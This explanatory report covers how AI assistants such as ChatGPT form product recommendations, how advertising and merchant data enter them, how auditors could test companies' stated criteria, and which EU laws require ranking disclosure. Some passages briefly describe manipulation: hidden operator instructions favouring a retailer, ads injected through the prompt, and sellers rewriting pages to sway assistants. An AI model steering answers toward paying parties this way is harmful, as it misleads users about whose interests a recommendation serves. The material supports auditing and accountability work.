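# Auditing the recommendation criteria of AI assistants

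## How an AI assistant arrives at a recommendation

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a conversational system that answers requests in its own words, often after searching the web. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. People use assistants to write, to study, and to decide which laptop to buy, which insurer to call or which website to trust. An answer counts as a recommendation if it names or ranks products, services, sellers or sources for the user to choose from. The companies that make the assistants publish short statements of what decides these recommendations, known as their stated criteria. An audit systematically tests a system's behaviour against a stated standard, which may be a company's own promise or a law.

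OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion people a week in October 2026. In August, an OpenAI executive said that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users at the time, so that is about 200 million people. The share of conversations that seek product advice is probably a good deal lower than 20%, because someone who asks about a laptop once in a week of homework questions may count in full.

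### Reading the request and searching

When a user in Germany types "a good laptop under 1,000 euros", the language model receives that request together with instructions that the operator, the company running the assistant, has placed before it. Users normally do not see these instructions, which can set the tone, the available tools and the handling of shopping questions. One added line in favour of a particular retailer could tilt every laptop answer without any sign on the user's screen. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites research on this technique, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues that compares ads injected through the prompt with ads inserted into a finished, ad-free answer.

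If the user has switched on memory, the system also adds facts from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of a laptop search that can take into account an interest in gaming shown in past conversations. Two people who type the same words may therefore get different laptops, each a reasonable fit, so an auditor can't treat a difference between users as evidence of a problem by itself.

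The system then decides whether to search the web and, if so, turns the request into a search query. *Deconstructing ChatGPT Shopping Research Part 1* (2025) describes this stage using the metadata that accompanied ChatGPT's answers in November 2025. It was written by a digital marketer who is also building a commercial tool for tracking these searches. The marketer twice entered the same prompt about toys for five-year-olds who love soccer. ChatGPT searched for toys suited to such children on the first run and for toys with benefits for soccer skills on the second. Two runs are only anecdotal evidence, but the query can vary for other requests too, because a language model writes it and the model's output varies. The laptop request could become a search for cheap laptops on one run and for student laptops on the next, and each search would bring back different reviewers and shops.

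The results an assistant retrieves depend first on the search engine. The marketer found that ChatGPT's results looked more like Google's than like those of Bing, the Microsoft search engine that OpenAI names as its partner. The evidence was thin (one example was an Amazon listing whose summary text matched Google's word for word). If the observation holds, the assistant's results reflect another company's ranking, including sellers' efforts to rank higher in it. Licensing could also affect what the assistant retrieves. It may have full access to the laptop reviews of a publisher that has licensed its archive to the assistant's maker, but get nothing from a rival that blocks its crawler.

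The system draws on merchant data as well as web pages. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how sellers send their catalogues and promotions to ChatGPT through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared format for such data. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had joined by March 2026. Products from merchants on Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops, are included automatically. Coverage is uneven for the user in Germany, because Best Buy, the only electronics specialist among the seven, sells in North America. A laptop missing from the catalogue can still turn up through a web search, but it may lack a current price or a picture, and this can affect what people buy even if nobody intends it to.

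### From search results to a named laptop

In the marketer's reading of the metadata, ChatGPT used the titles and short extracts from the search results as clues to the topic and the kind of answer expected. The language model then generated specific product names instead of picking them by comparing products in a catalogue, and some of the names appeared nowhere in the search results. In parallel, the system looked up each name in a separate product database. For one toy, the "Little Tikes TotSports Soccer Trainer", the lookup returned a Walmart offer at $19.19 and a rating of 4.8 from 19 reviews.

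If the assistant chooses laptops by the same process, it comes up with the name first and adds the price and rating afterwards as supporting detail. Its recommendations therefore depend a good deal on the training data. A brand that thousands of web pages discuss is likely to come up more readily than an equally good one with little written about it, and a laptop launched after the training data ends can be recommended only if the search finds it. The marketer inferred this from the traces of a simple search in one month of 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the process since.

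ChatGPT also has a slower mode, shopping research, which OpenAI launched that same month. It asks clarifying questions about things like budget and intended use, reads product pages and reviews for a few minutes, and lets the user mark suggestions as "Not interested" or "More like this" along the way. It then produces a buyer's guide with top products and their trade-offs. At launch it ran on a version of the GPT-5 mini model that OpenAI had trained for shopping by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that score well. The company trained the model to read trusted sites and cite reliable sources, and calls the results "organic". Which sites count as trusted is therefore also a criterion, and it matters a great deal to small review sites and new shops.

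To evaluate the mode, OpenAI measured the percentage of suggested products that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour or material. This is a useful test of competence, but a poor test of whether the assistant chooses neutrally among products that meet the requirements. Dozens of laptops cost less than 1,000 euros, and an answer that named any three of them would get full marks on price, regardless of why the assistant chose those three.

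Sellers have good reason to try to influence what an assistant recommends. They write the product descriptions in the feeds and on their own pages, and the assistant reads both. Qiu and Mei cite work by Aggarwal and colleagues on "generative engine optimization", the practice of rewriting web pages so that assistants draw on them more often. They also cite a study by Allouah and colleagues in which changes to sellers' descriptions shifted products' market share among shopping agents. Sellers can do all this without paying the assistant's maker and without the maker noticing.

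### Product cards, citations and advertisements

The interface then adds product cards and citations to the text. The cards show pictures, prices, ratings and merchants, and the citations usually link to only some of the pages that the system retrieved. The cards also contain a second recommendation, about where to buy, that is easy to overlook. In the toy example, the card read "Walmart + others", which named one shop but not its competitors. Which shop comes first matters to the shops, though it may not matter to a laptop maker.

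Advertisements come last. ChatGPT shows them to users of the Free and Go plans but not to Plus, Pro and Enterprise subscribers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the services, models and code that select ads are separate from those that write the answer. The ad system finds possible ads by turning the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model proposes candidates, further checks cover eligibility, relevance, advertisers' budgets and policy rules, and an auction settles placement and price. The ad then appears below the reply, with a short neutral introduction written by another model.

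Qiu and Mei describe the auction as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose one laptop maker bids 2 euros per click with a relevance of 0.9, and another bids 3 euros with a relevance of 0.5. The products are 1.8 and 1.5, so the lower bidder wins and pays 1.5 divided by 0.9, or about 1.67 euros per click. Relevance can draw on a wide context. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads reflect the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, the user's broader activity in ChatGPT.

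OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the answers. A separate ad system makes this more plausible, because the answer does not have to wait for the ad auction or include its result. However, advertising could still influence how the company trains the model, which merchants its catalogue covers and what its hidden instructions contain, and users cannot inspect any of these.

Ads in ChatGPT have spread quickly since OpenAI began testing them on some US users in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported that the company would keep them away from users it predicted to be under 18 and from topics such as health and politics, and that Free and Go users could avoid ads by accepting fewer daily messages. Ads reached eight more markets over the next six months, then 31 European countries, including Germany, in late August. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT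 Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September of Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after clicking an ad. The laptop shopper who did so would be taking advice from an agent that a seller sponsors, in much the same kind of chat as before.

Google has moved in the same direction in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that labelled ads were spreading from the United States to ten more countries, and that US users would also see them on follow-up questions. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) added that Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow before the end of the year. No EU country was on either list. *Google AI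 Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) showed that a single response can carry up to four ads. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) covered an analysis that found text ads on nearly a third of commercial keywords and found that the advertisers were rarely among the sources. This is only weak evidence that Google keeps ads separate from answers, since advertisers are often shops and the cited pages may simply be reviews.

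In May 2026, Qiu and Mei recorded that Microsoft's Copilot showed ads below its answers and that Anthropic had promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. They found no official documentation of paid ads in the Gemini app at that point. By December, Google was preparing to introduce ads in the app and planned to use conversations to identify commercial intent, according to Adegbola's *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (2026).

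### A ranked list and a composed answer

A classic ranked list, such as a page of search results or a price-comparison table, gives every item a position, usually based on a score. An auditor can easily record where a given laptop ranks, even if it is in 47th place, check again a week later, and test whether laptops that earn the site a commission rank higher than similar ones that do not.

An assistant asked to recommend a laptop may answer in two sentences, naming one model as the best all-rounder and another as worth a look if the user wants a bigger screen. The answer gives no scores and doesn't show which laptops were left out. The language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, and it need not hold a table of laptops and their merits anywhere. Product cards appear in an order, which provides some ranking, but the wording around them can matter more. For example,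 the text above one card may say "a safe choice for most people", while the text above the next says "fine if money is tight".

Qiu and Mei offer a way to define a tilt without any ranking. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences, c the context of the conversation and π some commercial intervention in the system, such as a payment or an altered instruction. The influence of the intervention is then a difference between two probabilities:

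ATE(π; u, c) = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments. The first probability is the chance that the assistant recommends x with the intervention in place, and the second is the chance without it. If 40 of every 100 answers to the laptop request name a certain model with the intervention and 25 do without it, the influence is 15 percentage points. The second probability is hard for anyone outside the company to estimate, because users see only the live version and have no copy without the intervention to compare it with.

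Qiu and Mei distinguish the promotion of a specific product from framing, in which the answer favours a whole category or a way of looking at the choice. For example, an answer that dwells on battery life helps the makers of long-lasting laptops without mentioning any of them. Software can find a product name in a text, but framing can be detected only by comparing the answer with a baseline. The causes are even harder to tell apart, because a paying advertiser, a company that favours its own products and an outside seller who manipulates web pages can all produce similar effects. The remedies differ: disclosure for advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preference and better security for manipulation.

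### Who wants to check, and what they can see

Most people who want to audit an assistant have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see what happens in between. They can use the website or app that ordinary users see, or the API (application programming interface), which lets developers send requests to a model directly. The API is easier to automate, but requests sent through it may bypass the memory, hidden instructions and merchant data that shape an answer in the app. Auditors can sometimes see a little of the internal process, as the marketer did by reading ChatGPT's metadata, but a company can remove that access at any time.

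The laptop shopper sees a single conversation and cannot know what the assistant would have told someone else. Researchers can send the same request hundreds of times and vary one detail at a time. Consumer groups can do the same, and can also ask their members what they saw. Sellers know what they put in their product feeds and how many visitors the assistant sends them, but they do not see the conversations in which it recommended a competitor. Advertisers also see little. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT matches ads to queries that OpenAI's system writes and advertisers cannot see, and that the company has no plans for reports at the level of individual prompts. Where the law allows it, regulators can demand the instructions, retrieved pages and auction records behind a given answer, if the company has kept them.

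## What companies say decides a recommendation, and how to test it

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* contains the most detailed stated criteria for shopping. It covers how ChatGPT chooses which products to show and which shops to list once the user has selected a product.

OpenAI says that when ChatGPT recommends products, it considers the request and its context, including memory and custom instructions (preferences that a user writes once for all conversations). It also draws on product data from merchants and outside providers, other third-party content, what the model generated before it received any search results, and OpenAI's safety standards and product policies. How much each factor matters depends on the request. ChatGPT "will focus more on price" if the user gives a budget of $30, but it may focus on something else if the user does not mention price.

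The list of criteria for merchants is shorter. ChatGPT ranks them on "factors like availability, price, quality" and on whether they are the maker or primary seller of the item. OpenAI expects the rankings to change, for example by becoming more personalised. The price in the initial answer usually comes from the first merchant listed, and OpenAI warns that it may not be the lowest.

### How OpenAI's criteria have changed

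OpenAI described the ranking of merchants quite differently when it launched ChatGPT's shopping features on 28 April 2025. It did not yet accept product feeds from merchants, and outside data providers supplied the listings. PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement from that week that these providers "predominantly determined" the placement of merchants. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants* noted that ChatGPT did not re-rank merchants on price, shipping or return policies. A shop that cut a laptop's price by 50 euros that May therefore had no reason to expect a higher place, unless the provider's own ranking took price into account.

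In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), products with Instant Checkout got no preference in product results. However, when ranking merchants that sold the same product, ChatGPT considered availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller "and whether Instant Checkout is enabled". OpenAI said the aim was a better experience for users, but it also earned a fee on each completed purchase.

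OpenAI pulled back from Instant Checkout, the checkout inside ChatGPT, in March 2026. Few shops had used it. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a press report of a dozen live Shopify merchants, while Shopify had put the number closer to 30. The help page no longer lists Instant Checkout among the factors.

OpenAI has also removed a statement about partnerships. In an earlier version of *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, it said that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that they were not ads, "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In the current version, it says only that product results are not ads and refers readers to the list of factors. OpenAI may just have tidied the page, and the deletion is not evidence that partners now get better treatment. It still matters to auditors, because a finding that partner retailers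 did better would have contradicted the old statement but would not clearly contradict anything on the current page.

Auditors therefore need dated copies of the criteria. The help page shows only how long ago OpenAI last updated it ("2 hours ago", for example), with no list of changes. A test that found no effect of price on the order of shops would have agreed with OpenAI's description in May 2025 but would count against the current one.

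### What the companies say about advertising

OpenAI set out its promise on advertising in January 2026, a few weeks before the first ads ran. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) calls this promise "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence the answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI's FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses.

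The criteria for choosing ads have also changed. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (February 2026) said that if several advertisers were eligible, ChatGPT would first show the ad most relevant to the conversation. The FAQ now lists both relevance and advertisers' bids. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

In November 2026 OpenAI gave businesses another way to appear in ChatGPT. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) describes how companies can claim a verified profile, update their prices and stock, and see how often ChatGPT mentions them. Some US firms can also set up an agent that talks to customers, and can pay for ads that lead to it. OpenAI says that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends a business. On its sign-up page, *Businesses in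 ChatGPT*, OpenAI invites firms to "understand and shape how you show up". This is compatible with its promise to users if firms shape how they appear by supplying accurate information and not by paying, but a firm can update its profile and buy ads in the same month.

Qiu and Mei compared other companies' official statements as of May 2026, which mostly concern where ads appear. Google said that ads from existing campaigns could run above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, its search engine's generated summaries. Its usual auction system ranks the ads. Microsoft said that Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose an ad and introduces it in an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. An auditor who counts brand names in Copilot's output has to separate those introductions from the answer.

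Perplexity, an AI search company, said that an algorithm ranks its product listings and that advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products. An algorithm can take payment into account, so only the statement about advertisers rules out paid placement, and it covers only related products. Amazon, which is not in the comparison, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, so a promise about advertising would not settle whether its assistant favours Amazon's products.

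### Three kinds of testable claim

To test such a statement, an auditor has to turn it into a prediction about what the assistant will do. Here x stands for the listed factors, such as price and availability (in Qiu and Mei's formula, it stood for the product), and z stands for a factor that the company does not list or says it ignores, such as payment. P(item | x, z) is the probability that the assistant recommends an item given x and z.

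A responsiveness claim predicts that improving a listed factor raises the chance of a recommendation. If price is a factor, a shop should come first more often when it sells a laptop for 899 euros than when it sells the same laptop for 949 euros and nothing else has changed:

P(item | 899 euros, other factors) > P(item | 949 euros, other factors)

An auditor can find out whether an assistant uses a shop's current price only by changing the price, or by waiting for the shop to change it. Even if cheaper shops tend to come first, the assistant might favour a discount chain because many web pages call it cheap, without using the current price. A shop that already comes first every time can't rise further, so a fair test covers many products and looks for an effect in a good share of them.

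An exclusion claim predicts that an unlisted factor makes no difference when the listed factors stay the same:

P(item | x, z) = P(item | x, z′)

Here z could mean that the laptop's maker advertises and z′ that it does not. In Qiu and Mei's terms, the influence of payment is zero. It has to be zero for every kind of user and conversation, because payment could help advertisers in laptop conversations and hurt them in phone conversations, and the two effects could average out to zero.

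Holding x fixed is difficult. Companies that advertise tend to be large and have many reviews, so an assistant that reads reviews will name them often even if it ignores payment. An advertising campaign may also lead people to write about a laptop on pages that the assistant later reads. Both effects would produce a difference between advertisers and other companies without breaking a promise that payment plays no direct part.

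No test can prove that two probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose ChatGPT names a laptop in 30% of 200 answers before its maker starts to advertise and in 30% of 200 answers afterwards. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so payment could still have a sizeable effect. With 2,000 answers in each group, the margin falls to about 3 points. An auditor who finds no effect should therefore report the largest effect that the test could have missed.

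A weight claim is a claim that one factor counts for more than another. It requires a common unit, because whether price matters more than being the maker depends on the size of the price difference. Suppose that, for one laptop, the maker's own shop comes ahead of a reseller in 70 of 100 answers when both charge the same, and in 50 of 100 when the reseller charges 40 euros less. Being the maker is then worth about 40 euros for that laptop. The figure could be quite different for a phone or a toaster.

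An assistant follows its stated criteria if the claims in those criteria are true of its recommendations, across the requests the criteria cover. This definition concerns behaviour, so the system doesn't need to hold an explicit list of factors, and having one isn't enough if the recommendations don't change with those factors.

### What would refute OpenAI's statements about shops

Availability is the easiest factor to test. If a shop runs out of a laptop, ChatGPT should list the shop less often or lower down. If shops kept their places long after selling out, that would be evidence against OpenAI's statement that availability is a factor. OpenAI says that price and shipping updates may take some time to appear but doesn't say how long, so the auditor has to choose a waiting period and justify it.

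The claim that price affects the order of shops is also a responsiveness claim. One expensive shop at the top of the list does not refute it, because OpenAI says that the first price may not be the lowest. The evidence against it would be a series of price cuts across many products that left the order of shops unchanged. OpenAI also makes the narrower claim that the cheapest option ChatGPT is aware of may carry a "Best price" label. A single screenshot is enough to show an error if the label appears on one offer and the same list contains a cheaper one.

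"Quality" is too vague to test. The merchants on the list all sell the same product, so the word presumably refers to the shop, its service or its product data, but OpenAI does not say which. If an auditor found that customer ratings made no difference, OpenAI could reply that it measures quality by returns or delivery times. OpenAI's statement that its shopping research mode avoids "low-quality or spammy sites" has the same problem. Both statements would be testable if OpenAI said how it measures quality.

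Auditors can usually tell who made a laptop, but its "primary seller" is harder to identify. OpenAI also doesn't say whether being the maker or primary seller helps or hurts a shop's ranking, though it most likely helps. If makers' shops came first no more often than resellers with similar prices, stock and ratings, that would be evidence against this reading. Auditors can't change who made a laptop, so they would have to compare similar shops, and some unmeasured difference between them could explain the result.

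The words "factors like" have the largest effect on what an audit can conclude, because they make the list open-ended and so don't rule out any other factor. If ChatGPT favoured shops that pay OpenAI a commission, the sentence about merchants would still be true. For the same reason, the removal of Instant Checkout from the list doesn't show that ChatGPT stopped using it as a factor. OpenAI claims to exclude a factor only if it separately denies using it.

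The 2025 checkout shows that an outside auditor may be unable to check even a company's denial that payments affect its recommendations. Enabling the checkout was a listed ranking factor, but every merchant who enabled it also paid a fee on the resulting purchases. If those merchants ranked higher, an auditor could not tell whether the reason was the convenience of the checkout or the revenue it brought OpenAI. An auditor could have separated the two if some merchants had offered the checkout without paying the fee.

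Sellers can run some of these tests themselves. A laptop shop with a verified profile can change a price and watch how often ChatGPT mentions the shop. However, OpenAI supplies the count, which doesn't show the shop's place in a list and will also rise when more people ask about laptops.

### What would refute the statements about products and ads

OpenAI says that ChatGPT may show a product when it "perceives" the product to be relevant to the user's intent. No recommendation could contradict this, since OpenAI can say of any odd choice that ChatGPT perceived it as relevant. In its September 2025 announcement, OpenAI went further and said that ChatGPT ranked products "purely on relevance", which means that nothing else affects the ranking. An auditor could test this claim with two listings that differ only in whether the seller pays OpenAI.

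The statement about budgets is a fairly precise weight claim. It compares the weight of price in a request with a budget and in one without. The auditor should vary prices below the limit, for instance from $29 to $24, because a cut from $32 to $29 may help only by bringing the product under the limit. If the cut to $24 helps no more in the request with a budget than in the one without, the claim is wrong for that kind of product.

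The promise that ads do not influence answers is an exclusion claim, but it can cover several causes. One is the presence of an ad in the conversation. Free users can switch ads off, so an auditor can send the same requests from Free accounts with and without ads. If a brand appeared more often in the answers given to accounts that could see its ads, that would be evidence against the promise. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence for it, because OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot see the ads by default, and favouritism towards advertisers could affect both groups equally.

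Another possible cause is the advertiser's payment. To test it, an auditor needs companies that start or stop advertising, ideally at random. A researcher could recruit 40 small laptop makers, randomly choose 20 to run an ad campaign, and compare how often ChatGPT names each group before and after. OpenAI's statement that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends a business suits this test well because it specifies both the cause and the outcome. But the statement covers only frequency, so it could be true even if ChatGPT described advertisers more warmly after they paid.

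If advertising influenced the model's training, comparing accounts would not reveal it, because every account would get the same bias. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot audit whether answers favour a product without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process (further training that adjusts a finished model). This is true of a bias that existed before the test began, but an outsider can measure the effects of payments that start and stop.

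OpenAI also says that when users share an ad with ChatGPT to ask about it, advertisers do not influence the responses. This can hardly be literally true, because the advertiser wrote the text that ChatGPT is discussing. A more reasonable reading is that the ad's wording does not improve ChatGPT's verdict on the product. An auditor could test this by running two ads for the same laptop, one plain and one full of praise, and asking ChatGPT the same question about each.

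The broadest promises are the hardest to test. OpenAI says that answers are "objectively useful", "most helpful" and "independent and unbiased", but gives no measure for any of them. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ads had no impact on its "consumer trust metrics". Trust is a poor measure of independence, since users who do not notice bias have no reason to trust the assistant less.

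## Laws that require ranking criteria to be disclosed

OpenAI wrote its stated criteria in its own words and has changed them several times. Three EU laws give some online services less freedom by requiring them to publish their "main parameters", the legal term for the most significant factors that determine a ranking. The laws cover different kinds of service, so what an assistant must disclose depends on whether it counts as a search engine, a marketplace or something else.

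### Rules that protect sellers

The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that reach their customers through online services. Under Article 5, an online intermediation service, such as a marketplace, must set out the main parameters of its ranking in its terms and conditions with sellers and give reasons for their relative importance. A search engine usually has no contract with the websites it ranks, so it must publish its main parameters and their relative importance where anyone can read them without logging in. It must write this description in plain language and keep it up to date.

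Both kinds of description must show sellers whether, how and how much their products' characteristics affect the ranking. A search engine also has to explain the effect of a website's design, for example whether a laptop shop ranks lower if its pages work badly on phones.

A company that lets sellers pay to improve their ranking must explain how they can do so and how payment affects the ranking. This includes indirect payment, such as taking up an extra service that leads to a better ranking. OpenAI's Instant Checkout was a paid feature that counted in the ranking of merchants, so the rule would probably have covered it if OpenAI had offered it in the EU. Article 7 also requires companies to describe any special treatment they give their own products.

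The regulation defines "ranking" broadly. For a search engine, it means the relevance given to search results, whatever technology the company uses, and the preamble mentions visual highlights as well as order. An answer that calls one laptop the best all-rounder could therefore count as a ranking, even without a list.

Companies do not have to disclose their algorithms, or details that would help people harm consumers by manipulating the results, but they cannot cite commercial interests as a reason to withhold the main parameters. According to the preamble, the description should at least be based on actual data about how relevant each parameter is. This may be harder for the maker of an assistant than for a marketplace. A marketplace that scores laptops with a formula can read the weights from the formula, while OpenAI would probably have to run experiments on ChatGPT to find out how much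 price affects its recommendations.

The regulation's weak point is enforcement. Trade associations, public bodies and individual businesses can ask a national court to stop an infringement. Member states must adopt "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" measures, but the regulation does not require them to impose fines or to investigate on their own initiative. A search engine that publishes nothing could therefore face a fine in one country and only a court order in another.

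### Rules that protect consumers

*Directive (EU) 2019/2161* added two rules on search results to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law against misleading consumers. Member states had to apply the new rules from May 2022.

Article 7(4a) covers services that let consumers search for products from different sellers, such as price-comparison sites. The service has to state the main ranking parameters and their relative importance in a section that users can reach directly from the results. A general description of the default ranking is enough, and the company does not have to adapt it to each query. Leaving out this information is unlawful if doing so is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

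Article 7(4a) does not apply to providers of online search engines because, according to the preamble, the Platform-to-Business Regulation already requires them to publish their main parameters. The exemption therefore makes sense only while that regulation remains in force.

Point 11a of Annex I does apply to search engines. It is on a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show that the practice influenced anyone. It bans providing search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or payment made "specifically for achieving higher ranking". A higher commission in exchange for a better position counts as such a payment, but an ordinary listing fee does not. If ChatGPT favoured laptop shops that paid a standard commission, OpenAI could argue that the shops were paying for sales rather than ranking. The rule does not cover licensing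 deals in which OpenAI pays a publisher, although these may affect which laptop reviews ChatGPT reads.

National authorities enforce both rules. When authorities from several countries act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries, or at least 2 million euros if turnover figures are unavailable. Harmed consumers can also claim remedies such as compensation. According to a Commission review of the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024), the Netherlands and Poland allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover for unfair practices, but no authority had yet used the new rules on fines in a coordinated case.

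### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law on online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. Article 27 covers recommender systems, automated systems that suggest information to users or decide its order. Companies must set out the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, explain why these parameters matter more than others, and list any options users have to change them. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that these rules mainly protect consumers, whereas the Platform-to-Business Regulation protects only businesses.

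Article 27 applies only to online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that store information for their users and spread it to the public. Prighter's *Recommender system transparency* reproduces the article under its official section heading, "Additional provisions applicable to providers of online platforms". Another law firm's guide, Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, concludes that the duty does not apply to search engines, even very large ones.

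Article 38 of the DSA covers very large platforms and very large search engines. According to a European Parliament summary, they must offer users a recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess characteristics such as a person's interests. The drafting is untidy, because the DSA defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses. Article 27 names only platforms. Article 38 begins "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27", so one could argue that very large search engines must comply with both, but this cross-reference is a weak basis for extending Article 27 to them.

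Article 38 could help auditors even though it does not require companies to disclose any criteria. If ChatGPT had a mode without profiling, an auditor could compare the laptops it recommends in that mode with those it recommends to an account full of old conversations about gaming. The auditor could then attribute some of the differences between users' recommendations to profiling.

Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but imposing them takes time. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, 200 million euros in May 2026, about two years after bringing it under the DSA's strictest rules.

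### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the DSA's category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. PPC Land reported 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only other services in the category. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they count users.

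The designation gives OpenAI four months to prepare for the DSA's strictest duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. From January 2027 the company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, allow outside audits, give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of ads. Under the legal text published by the Council of the EU, the risk assessment has to consider consumer protection and the systems that select ads. It could therefore cover biased recommendations, but it is not a public list of ranking criteria.

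The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web".

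Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had made a fuller case for this view in February. They argued that "any format" includes a written summary, and pointed to the preamble of the EU's AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches all websites and combines what it finds into a single output. They also cited an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. ChatGPT lets publishers keep their pages out of its search results with the same kind of tags that Google uses. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reached the same conclusion, but noted that no court had yet interpreted the definition for generative AI.

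The main objection is that a search engine leads users to pages that other people wrote, whereas ChatGPT writes the answer itself. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, questioned whether generating content is the same as searching, although it accepted that the definition does not specify a format. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam, who sees ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something like a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for such a publisher. These objections show that the definition does not cover everything ChatGPT does, but they are less convincing for the laptop answer, which ChatGPT writes after reading ten websites.

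The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform instead. The Next Web argues that this might have helped OpenAI avoid liability, because platforms are partly protected from liability for what their users upload. OpenAI could then have tried to present ChatGPT's answers as other people's content. But a platform would also have had to publish its main parameters under Article 27, so the Commission's choice spared OpenAI that disclosure duty.

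Lorente and Gardhouse argue that answers ChatGPT gives without searching should count as well, because the model has absorbed much of the web during training and meets the same need for information. This argument is weaker, because the definition requires a search of websites and a model that answers from its training data does not search any. The AI Act's preamble likewise describes a chatbot that searches before it answers.

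In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million people are users of the search function, only part of ChatGPT's audience. They compare the decision with the one on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also suggest that the chat function could be a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. Even if the Commission agreed, that would not require OpenAI to disclose ranking criteria for ordinary conversations.

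### Which disclosure duties reach ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a duty to disclose its ranking parameters under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, not because of designation as a search engine under the DSA. PPC Land attributed this duty to designation, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* listed recommender transparency among the duties that follow from designation. The regulation defines a search engine in almost the same words as the DSA but sets no minimum number of users, so it should also cover smaller assistants that search the web. National courts could still decide that a chatbot is not a search engine under the regulation, but they would have to explain why nearly identical words mean different things in the two laws.

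OpenAI's shopping help page would probably fall short of Article 5 if it were the company's only disclosure. It lists factors without putting them in order of importance, and it covers products and shops but not the other websites that ChatGPT ranks. It also has no list of changes, although the preamble says companies should make changes to their main parameters easy to identify.

Merchants that send product data to OpenAI presumably accept its terms, and ChatGPT helps them find buyers, so ChatGPT may be an online intermediation service for them. OpenAI would then have to explain its ranking in those terms. A laptop shop that ChatGPT finds through a web search has no such contract and can rely only on the public description.

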